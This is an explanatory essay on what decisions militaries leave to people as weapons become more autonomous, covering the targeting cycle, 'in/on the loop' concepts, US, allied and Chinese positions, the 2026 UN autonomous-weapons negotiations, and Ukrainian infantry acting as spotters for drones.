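# The roles militaries leave to people as weapons become more autonomous

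## How work is divided between people and machines in the use of force

Military automation means giving machines tasks that soldiers used to perform in finding, tracking and attacking an enemy. The first guided weapons date from the Second World War, and since the 1980s ships and air-defence batteries have carried systems that, once switched on, shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. At least thirty countries own such systems, according to *What degree of human involvement should there be* (Sauer and Scharre, 2021), the German researcher Frank Sauer's interview with Paul Scharre. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. More recently, software has come into use for tasks before the shot, such as picking out a target, and in cheap drones.

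Residual roles are the tasks that people still perform after machines have taken over the others. Some consist of making decisions, while others consist of watching or being shot at. Human judgment over the use of force is an informed and free decision that changes whether, when or against whom force is used. A person can hold a residual role, even one that sounds important, without making any such decision.

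### One drone strike, step by step

Armed forces describe an attack as a targeting cycle: find, fix, track, choose, engage, assess. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a howitzer stands under a camouflage net several kilometres behind a front. The unit hunting it has a reconnaissance drone and a few first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small attack drones that a pilot flies using the onboard camera.

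To find the gun, someone used to watch hours of video, looking for a barrel or wheel tracks. Recognition software can now scan the same video and draw a box around anything that resembles a gun, so the person checks the boxes instead of searching all the video. Fixing the gun means locating it precisely enough to attack. An analyst once did this by matching the picture to a map, but software now computes the coordinates from the drone's position and camera angle. If the crew tows the gun away, either a person or an image tracker can keep the camera on it.

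The commander then decides whether the gun is worth a drone and whether the attack is lawful. Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply. Distinction requires him to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if he expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require him to do what is feasible to check the target, choose the means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. These rules are harder to apply to a howitzer beside an inhabited farmhouse than to one in an empty field, and the box on the screen gives no information about the farmhouse. Software can still rank the gun against other targets and propose which drone to send.

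To engage the gun, the pilot used to fly the drone by hand all the way in. Jamming often cuts the video link as the drone drops low, so developers added terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks the gun and software steers the drone the rest of the way. After marking the gun, the pilot may have no further control over the drone. To assess the strike, someone watches another drone's footage to see whether the gun burned, perhaps with software that compares images from before and after.

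Few units have all of this, and Scharre told Sauer that weapons often turn out less autonomous than their makers advertise. Militaries already divided the cycle among several people before software arrived. In Scharre's description of a cruise missile strike from a ship, targeteers plan the targets, others approve them, someone decides on the strike, a commander authorizes the launch, and another person may push the button.

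### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use some version of this definition, which is based on what the weapon does, regardless of how sophisticated it is. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a stricter definition in its doctrine papers of 2011 and 2017, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent. No weapon could do this at the time.

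Under the old British definition, autonomous weapons were still in the future, but under the functional definition they have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars to destroy, is one, and a landmine arguably is too. Scharre prefers the functional definition because definitions based on intelligence keep shifting. He observed that people call a machine autonomous while it seems mysterious, and merely automated once they understand how it works. The functional definition is broad, however, and puts a gun that shoots down mortar shells in the same class as a drone that hunts people. Tan wrote in July 2026, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that no one can agree on what the term means. For asking what people still do, though, the functional definition is more useful because it classifies weapons by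 task.

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for a person to decide on, but does not fire. Suppose two units run the same recognition software on the same video. In one, a detection launches the drone. In the other, a box appears on a screen and an officer taps "approve" two seconds later. By definition, only the first unit has an autonomous weapon. But if the officer sees nothing except the box and approves nearly every one, his approval adds only a two-second delay and a record of who gave it.

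The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) noted in *Humans in the Loop* that the Red Cross definition of autonomous weapons focuses on selecting and attacking targets, and so leaves out the people who build and use target-recommendation software, although their work can be just as lethal. Crootof had argued earlier that weapons with only nominal human involvement should be called "effectively autonomous".

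There is still a decent case for requiring a person's tap to approve each engagement. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre compared the person to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange. If every engagement has to wait for a human, one fault produces one bad shot, and someone gets a chance to notice before the next. A fully autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. The person has to notice the fault for this safeguard to work, but doesn't have to judge each target wisely.

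### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of these arrangements use a spatial metaphor. A person is in the loop if he must approve each engagement, on the loop if he can stop it, and out of the loop if he can do neither after activation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the metaphor with a causal test. Someone in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no decision without his contribution. Someone on the loop is a switch, because the process runs to its end by default but he can divert it. The operator of the American C-RAM, a radar-directed gun that defends bases against rockets, artillery and mortars, is a gate because he must authorize each shot. Many similar systems elsewhere have a mode in which the operator is only a switch.

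The labels specify a person's position but not what he can do there, as an accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows. A Patriot air-defence battery picked up what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so "ready" amounted to an order to fire. A Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre's CNAS report counts this as an engagement with a human in the loop. That seems right by the causal test, since the battery would not have fired without the operator's act, even though he did not know his act would make it fire.

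Crootof and colleagues deliberately define "in the loop" broadly, to include anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, even overseers whom others would place "on the loop". The definition does not require that the person be effective, because lawmakers so often put people into these positions without making sure that they can do anything. Baum and Laux likewise hold that putting a person in the position is not enough unless that person also has capacity, information and authority.

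Another difficulty is deciding which loop a person should be in. Crootof and colleagues use the elevator as their example. No human has been in the loop for moving the cabin since elevator operators left, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Weapons have the same ambiguity. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes search-and-destroy drones for which a person sets the search area, confirms the targets the drones identify, and then authorizes fire. Such a mission has at least three points of control, and a different person could be responsible for each. In a monograph on lethal autonomous weapons, Deveraux (2026) recommended that the Pentagon stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and define what appropriate human judgment means throughout the engagement. The advice is sensible, but it also makes it easier to find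 human judgment somewhere in the process and consider the matter settled.

### What militaries keep people for

The best-known account, Scharre's CNAS report, describes three roles for people. An essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to complete the attack accurately. A moral agent decides whether force is appropriate, for instance whether a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. A person acting as a fail-safe steps in when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

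His example is from the Kosovo war, when two American F-15E aircraft went after a mobile radar in Serbia on 17 April 1999. One of them launched a guided weapon at coordinates from the air operations centre, and the weapons officer steered it by remote control, using the camera in its nose. Twelve seconds from impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he said "I'm ditching in this field" and steered the weapon into open ground. The officer held all three roles. With a satellite-guided bomb, he would no longer have been an essential operator, but he could have kept the other two roles if he had a view of the target and a way to abort.

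Scharre expected machines to take over the essential operator's work and thought the roles of moral agent and fail-safe would be much harder to automate. His model was C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortars. But an operator he quotes describes the job as a final check that the object is a rocket or mortar and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, after which he "just presses the button". This operator acts as a fail-safe and has little moral judgment to make, because the target is only a rocket or mortar shell.

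Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini define "meaningful human control", the demand that human involvement in the use of force be substantial and not just nominal, through three roles that they derive from obligations rather than usefulness. The law of armed conflict requires a fail-safe actor, who keeps a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. Criminal law requires an accountability attractor, someone whose intent or knowledge a court could establish if the attack turned out to be a crime. Human dignity requires a moral agency enactor, so that a decision to kill traces back to a human intention. Control is meaningful only if people fill all three roles. The accountability attractor is the main addition to Scharre's roles, but it is problematic because a person can easily be blamed for something they had no power over, which Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

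Crootof and colleagues looked beyond weapons, at medicine, welfare and policing too, and asked why regulators put a human into a machine's decision at all. They found nine reasons, not all of them flattering:

- corrective: to fix errors, adjust a sound output to odd circumstances, or offset bias
- resilience: to back the system up when it breaks, or to stop it
- justificatory: to give reasons for the decision
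- dignitary: to show respect for the people it affects
- accountability: to carry the liability or the blame
- stand-in: to prove that somebody has done something about the machine
- friction: to slow things down
- "warm body": to preserve a human's job
- interface: to link the system to its users

The corrective role can be very useful. When Michigan let software accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involved, a later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the accusations, 44 percent were wrong, which is still a very high error rate but less than half as high. However, a stand-in does not have to correct anything, and a warm body only has to be present. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. Armed forces are also somewhat attached to the warm-body role. Scharre (2015), in *The Human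 Element in Robotic Warfare*, complained that one person could already control several aircraft, but that the cultural presumption of one pilot per aircraft was holding this back.

All three lists assume that people will keep some of the thinking. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) doubted this. Scharre pictures human-machine teams as centaurs, with a human head on an animal body. Sparrow and Henschke expected minotaurs, with a bull's head on a human body. Artificial intelligence had advanced faster than robotics, so machines would identify targets and set priorities while people carried ammunition, dug positions and cleared buildings. Amazon's warehouses already worked this way, with software directing workers to the items they had to fetch. Drones had hidden the pattern, they argued, because machines move more easily through air than through mud. They also saw a moral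 case for the arrangement, because machine direction may prevent friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive. The forecast depends on robots staying clumsy, but it describes some of soldiers' current work rather well.

Five roles stand out among those left to people. A sensor watches and reports so that drones can strike. A decoy or probe goes forward to draw fire that reveals the enemy's positions. An approver of targets accepts or rejects what software proposes. An authorizer in advance sets the class of target, the area and the time window within which a weapon acts after launch. An operator of last resort stops the machine, or does its work, when it errs or fails. Approvers and operators of last resort clearly resemble earlier roles in the lists above. Baum and Laux call the authorizer's kind of control "anticipatory", but they count it as control only where the person can revisit the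 limits in light of what the system does. The sensor and the probe appear on none of the lists and fit only the minotaur model.

### Five conditions of judgment

None of these titles establishes whether the person exercises judgment. Crootof and colleagues think a human might legitimately bear responsibility for a machine-assisted decision if he has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. These requirements can be stated more concretely as five conditions: independent information, time, competence, freedom to refuse, and a refusal that takes effect. The last two are both parts of power.

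This is a working test, not a legal standard, and a person can meet all five conditions and still order an unlawful attack. No treaty contains the test, and a treaty of any kind looks distant. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum for the subject, agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

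A person checking a machine's output has independent information if they know something about the target that did not come from that machine. The F-15E crew had it because their coordinates came from the operations centre, while the camera showed them the steeple. The Patriot operator acted on the battery's report of a missile and did not know that the track was false.

How much time a person needs depends on the decision. The F-15E crew had nine seconds, which was enough to decide whether one object was a radar or a church. A crew under a salvo of missiles may have less than that for each of many objects, which is why so many countries bought defences that fire without human approval. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, adds that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is strongest in the same conditions that make autonomy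 necessary.

Competence requires understanding both the war and the machine. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that the new computer system was probably wrong. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The Patriot operator, who did not realise what "ready" would do, did not understand his own equipment as well. That may be normal rather than a personal failing. John Hawley, who had worked with the Patriot for decades, warned in a 2017 paper for CNAS that the role left to the human is difficult to prepare for and to perform.

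A C-RAM operator is free to refuse, at least on paper, because the job is to withhold fire when something looks wrong. Petrov had no such freedom. Soviet doctrine required him to report the attack to higher headquarters, and he exercised judgment by breaking that rule. People can sometimes exercise judgment even when one of the conditions for it, the freedom to refuse, is missing, but an army that depends on an officer's disobedience has hardly provided for his judgment.

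A person's veto works only if it can still stop the weapon. After the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, its operators could regain control and stop it, and Scharre thinks this kept single accidents from turning into mass fratricide. Many guided weapons, by contrast, cannot be recalled after launch. Scharre also describes a "fail-deadly" setting, in which an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link, for example through jamming, may go on to attack new targets that nobody has approved, and its supervisor can no longer veto those attacks.

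## What governments and armed forces say people must decide

Most military powers say in writing that people remain responsible for the use of force, but their texts differ on what the responsible person must do and when. A rule might require a person to approve every target, or it might only require them to set limits before launch, keep a way to stop the weapon, or answer for the result afterwards. None of the main American, British, NATO, Chinese, Russian, Israeli or UN texts requires a person to approve each engagement with conventional weapons.

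### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known of these texts is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, the design of a weapon with autonomous functions must let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate rule requires those who authorize, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

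The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats defended this omission in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that the right level of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. They also distinguished judgment from control, arguing that a person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without steering it during the attack.

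This argument has some merit, because a level of involvement strict enough for a drone hunting vehicles in a town would make a ship's anti-missile gun useless, while one loose enough for the gun would allow almost anything in the town. The drawback is that violations are hard to show. If a commander sends a weapon to look for air-defence radars for six hours over 400 square kilometres, neither he nor his critics can tell from the directive whether six hours was too long. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes that the phrase is established policy but "has lacked a clear definition".

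The directive permits autonomous weapons, sets conditions for building and fielding them, and requires senior officials to review most new ones. It does not require a human to approve each shot, though people often assume it does. An operator can activate such a weapon and take no further action. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

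The rules are tighter for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon loses its communications link, it may not select new targets. This rules out the "fail-deadly" setting Scharre described, at least for semi-autonomous weapons. A developer who wants that setting has to submit the weapon for review as an autonomous one.

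Of the five conditions of judgment, the directive deals best with competence. It requires training for operators and an interface that clearly shows the weapon's state and how to switch its functions on and off. Such a rule could have helped the Patriot crew of 2003. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require the operator to have any information about the target from a source other than the weapon.

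### What the Senate committee would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to give the phrase more content in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment", adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and lists what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators
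- a method of intervening or terminating
- fail-safes that let people take manual control
- adequate monitoring data for whoever controls the system
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The draft comes closer to describing the conditions for judgment than the directive's one phrase does. A means of termination lets an operator who objects to an attack stop it. Monitoring data gives him a basis for refusing, though it comes from the machine he is supposed to be checking. The target records would not help during an attack, but they would be useful to investigators afterwards, as would the draft's proposed repository of failures and near misses.

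The list is hard to apply to a weapon that flies out of radio contact. A strict reading of the supervision rule would ban such a weapon, while a loose reading would let supervision end at launch, so the rule would change little. Much would also depend on testing by the Pentagon's operational test office, which the draft requires to check that systems work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request, however, would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

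The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Most of the language on human judgment came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted that language into the draft. Both chambers still have to pass the committee's draft and the president has to sign it before it becomes law, and provisions often change or disappear during that process.

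### Nuclear launch as a reserved decision

The Senate draft contains one flat prohibition, on using autonomy or AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A bipartisan group in Congress sought the same ban in 2023.

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is one of the few points about military AI on which the United States and China have explicitly agreed.

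Governments probably find it easy to agree that a person must decide on a nuclear launch because they give up so little by agreeing. A launch is a single decision that belongs to one leader, and no government has an obvious use for a machine that would make it for him. An army that fires thousands of drones a day would probably give up much more if a person had to decide on each strike.

The prohibition is also narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision to launch but not the information used to make it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June 2026 that would also have banned the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left out the targeting ban. Under the committee's wording, software could propose targets and rank the options, and a president with a few minutes to decide would choose among them. In 1983 the Soviet computer only issued warnings,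 and a ban on machine launch would not have given Petrov his reasons for doubting them.

### The push to field more autonomy

While the committee was writing its draft, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A national security memorandum he signed the same month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Xinhua's Tan Jingjing (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, wrote that the government had still not published a new version by late September. The Pentagon could tighten, define or drop the judgment standard in a revision without a vote in Congress.

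The US military's organisation is also changing. In July, Williams (2026, *Under new management*) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The services were already planning for such machines. The Army, for example, wants robots instead of soldiers to make first contact with an enemy.

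Vincent (2026) obtained the Pentagon's timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but according to the memo, dated 30 November, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass legislation.

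The command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and deliver combat power "while winning the cost exchange". It does not mention human judgment, but mission statements rarely recite policy, and the directive would apply to this command as to any other. The incentives are a better reason for concern. If superiors judge a headquarters by how many cheap drones it fields and how much each exchange of fire costs, having an operator for every drone looks like an expense.

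### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a contract dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted access to the AI company Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about weapons than their dispute suggested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them and could not be counted on to exercise the judgment that trained troops do. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but they would not let a supplier veto lawful operations. When the talks failed, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

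They could not simply compromise because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, so "all lawful purposes" includes their use, regardless of current plans. OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon that month, accepted a clause against using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause offers little protection if the policy requires only appropriate judgment, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy.

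Both sides had a decent argument. Elected governments, unlike software companies, answer to voters for how they fight. But a manufacturer may know better than the buyer how often its product fails, and the directive makes reliability a condition of fielding a weapon.

### Britain and NATO

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence, turns the policy's principles into duties for the ministry's staff. They must establish who is responsible for a system and define how people control it from design to disposal.

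At a UN expert group in September 2026, a British delegate argued that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls a weapon needs (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). She said it is critical that people make the judgments the law demands, and that the controls then give effect to those judgments. For example, an officer might decide that a weapon may attack vehicles in one valley before dawn, and a software boundary would then confine the weapon to the valley without further action by the officer.

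That is coherent and describes how armies already use many weapons. It also means that human involvement can end hours before the strike. "Context-appropriate" has the same weakness as the American term "appropriate", because the ministry that uses the weapon also decides what is appropriate in each context.

NATO reserves even less for people to decide. Its 2021 AI strategy commits allies to using AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with clear human responsibility. Under its governability principle, people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles apply to logistics software as much as to weapons, and they don't assign any step of the targeting cycle to a person. The allies own nearly all the weapons, and each ally decides for itself how the principles apply to its own.

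### China, Russia and Israel

China supports a ban in principle, but on a category of weapons so narrow that it may be empty. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, Chinese diplomats separated unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be terminated once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper presents the five together, so a weapon with an off switch seems to fall outside the ban, and it is hard to think of an army that would want a weapon with all five.

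Weapons in the paper's other category, "acceptable", can be highly autonomous, but they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than Directive 3000.09, because a weapon out of contact with its operator would not qualify. The paper does not classify the many weapons that people can stop only some of the time.

Officers and scholars of the People's Liberation Army often describe a division of labour in which people plan and machines execute, and one of their slogans is "unmanned platforms, manned systems". Elsa Kania's 2017 study for CNAS, *Battlefield Singularity*, found that some Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. These military writings contribute to a debate and are not orders, but they envisage a commander who exercises judgment in planning, whereas the diplomatic paper promises one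 who can always halt the machine. A commander can do both while communications work, but if they are jammed, he can no longer halt the machine and his control depends on the plan.

Russia accepts the principle of human control but insists that each state decide how to exercise it. Its papers for the UN talks list possible means, including reliable design, limits on target types, duration and area, and the ability to intervene or switch the weapon off. At the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Russia argued that existing law governs autonomous technologies. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that Russia cited its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

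Israel has made the most carefully argued case for leaving fewer decisions to people. Its delegate told the UN group in September that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. He objected to draft wording that required humans to "determine" that an attack would comply with the law, because states might read it as requiring a determination for each use. He argued that the text should focus on the legal outcome, not the decision-making process. Israel's version would allow direct or indirect control, "provided that the use of [lethal autonomous weapon systems] will comply" with humanitarian law.

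As the British delegate pointed out, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes proportionality a matter of judgment. Someone has to make that judgment before anyone can call the outcome of an attack lawful, which is why a person must judge each attack even if the weapon reliably stays within the law. Israel has not joined the protocol, and by its account the person who wrote the weapon's operating limits may already have exercised enough judgment.

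### How "human control" became "control and human judgment"

The UN expert group (CCW GGE on LAWS) negotiated over this wording through most of 2026. It started from the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which campaigns for a treaty, reported that in March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. WILPF linked the rejection to the US government's hostility to AI companies that limit the use of their technology.

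By September the chair had offered "control and human judgment" as a compromise. In this new order, "human" no longer describes "control". Greece was willing to accept the phrase because, under the draft, humans would still exercise the control. Pakistan's delegate objected that it could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Israel welcomed it because the older phrase could suggest that a person has continuous control over the weapon.

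The harder argument was over when people must exercise control. The chair's draft allowed them to do so directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Norway worried that this made a check before activation enough in every case, although Additional Protocol I also requires constant care during an operation. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore called that impossible, since an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat. Norway answered that Ireland's clause did not demand constant control, but only that a person be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one.

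Pakistan's delegate explained most clearly what was at stake. He said that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. An officer might check carefully that only military trucks use a road, then launch a drone to attack trucks there for six hours. In the third hour, villagers begin to flee along the road in their own trucks. The officer has met the standard of care, but to meet the standard of capacity he also needs a way to learn of the change and stop the drone. Only the standard of capacity includes the last of the five conditions of judgment, that a refusal takes effect.

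The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between the two camps. Its delegate agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The draft therefore listed measures such as limits on types of target, duration, area and scale. The ICRC considered these measures a minimum, whereas Canada and Israel did not regard them as obligations in every case. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which would make a weapon stop after, for example, three attacks until someone authorized more.

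In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) named parts of the draft that states must keep, including the requirement that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement of targets be adequately predictable and reliable. It called this requirement essential to making human control meaningful. A commander who approves an attack in advance must judge what the weapon will do, and can only guess if its behaviour is unpredictable. The draft lacked two rules the ICRC also wanted, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can change use quickly, as when a bus that carries soldiers in the morning carries civilians by noon.

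The predictability requirement was also deleted. On the last day of the session, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of several safeguards, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relayed an investigation by The Washington Post. Tan's account of the same investigation lists them: that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that a human review the military targets an AI system has identified before a strike. The talks took place behind closed doors, with about ten lawyers on each of the two teams, and the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. The review clause was the closest the UN text had come to requiring a person to approve targets. Several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon was revising at the time.

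The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair put on record just before adoption how to distinguish a person's choice of target from a machine's. The chair said the description excludes a weapon sent against a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves, but includes one that is given a class of targets and determines which objects to attack. Under this distinction, an officer selects targets by picking out four particular tanks, but not by entering "tanks" as a class.

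That distinction is useful, but it is harder to apply to networked weapons. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that one sensor may detect a target, another node may validate it and a third may strike, and that these parts can change from one attack to the next. People may not be able to tell in advance which combination counts as the weapon. That also makes it unclear whether an analyst who glances at a detection somewhere in the network is "operating the system".

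Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. The report is not a treaty, so no state has to accept a stricter reading than Turkey's.

The review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with the report. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The expert group received a mandate for 2027 and 2028, again under the consensus rule, and JURIST reports that states put off the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting ends. According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, a proposal to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions" lost those words early on the final Saturday after Russia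 objected. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

| Text | What it reserves to people | Binding? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"; choice of targets for semi-autonomous weapons only | On Pentagon personnel; the Pentagon can change it | What "appropriate" means; how long and how widely a weapon may hunt |
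| Senate committee draft (June 2026) | Supervision, intervention or termination, manual fail-safes; the decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Only if enacted | Weapons out of contact; AI in nuclear targeting |
| UK policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | "Context-appropriate human involvement", in real time or through limits set beforehand | On ministry staff, as internal rules | What each context requires |
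| NATO AI strategy (2021) | Responsibility; the ability to disengage or deactivate | No; a political commitment | Which decisions in an attack belong to a person |
| China's UN working paper (2022) | The ability to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | No | Weapons between the two categories; loss of contact |
| Russia's UN papers | Human control in a form that each state chooses | No | Nearly all of the detail |
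| Israel's UN statements (2026) | Judgment through design, limits, planning and activation | No | Whether anyone must assess the particular attack |
| UN expert group's report (September 2026) | "Control and human judgment", direct or indirect | No | Whether a person must be able to act on a new judgment after launch |
| UN review conference mandate (November 2026) | Nothing yet | No; it only sets the expert group's task | Content and legal form of the instrument |

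## Infantry as sensors for drones

The official texts on autonomy deal with people who activate, supervise or stop a weapon. Many Ukrainian infantrymen do none of these things. They sit in a hole near the front, report what they see or hear, and leave most of the killing to drone teams. Trench Art's *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* reported in August 2025 that the infantry now spot targets for drones, a reversal of their earlier roles.

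### From a noise in the trees to a strike

A position is usually a small dugout or basement with two or three soldiers. One keeps watch while another sleeps. Suppose the man on watch hears voices at dawn in a tree line 200 metres away. He radios the command post that at least two people are moving west. Officers there have live video from drones over the area, and a drone team turns a camera towards the trees. If the team finds two men and concludes they are Russian soldiers, a pilot steers an FPV drone into them or another drone drops a grenade, and a camera overhead shows the result.

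The man on watch helps to find the target and perhaps to fix its location. Other people track it, decide to attack it, carry out the attack and assess the result. Taras, a junior lieutenant who trains infantry for such positions, said in the Kyiv Independent's *Behind Ukraine’s manpower crisis lies a bleak new battlefield reality for infantry* (2025) that the infantry's main task was to spot targets for their own side's drones. When he fought in the 2023 counteroffensive, infantry still attacked and defended trenches. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine’s Kill Zone* also describes infantrymen as lookouts who call in drones.

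Rob Lee, a former US Marine who studies the war at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* in spring 2026 that drones do almost all the observation as well as most of the killing. Infantry in dugouts watch for what the drones' cameras miss, which sometimes includes Russian soldiers walking up to the dugout.

### Why they hold their fire

Russian infantry often advance with a Mavic, a small camera drone, following overhead. If Ukrainians open fire, the Mavic's operator can see where the shots came from, and some Russians go forward mainly to provoke such fire. FPV drones or artillery then attack the position, and Lee says the Russians can usually destroy it once they know where it is. Ukrainian brigade commanders therefore tell their men not to shoot unless they have to, typically when the Russians are within 20 or 30 metres. At that distance the Russians may well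 find the position anyway, so holding fire does less to protect it.

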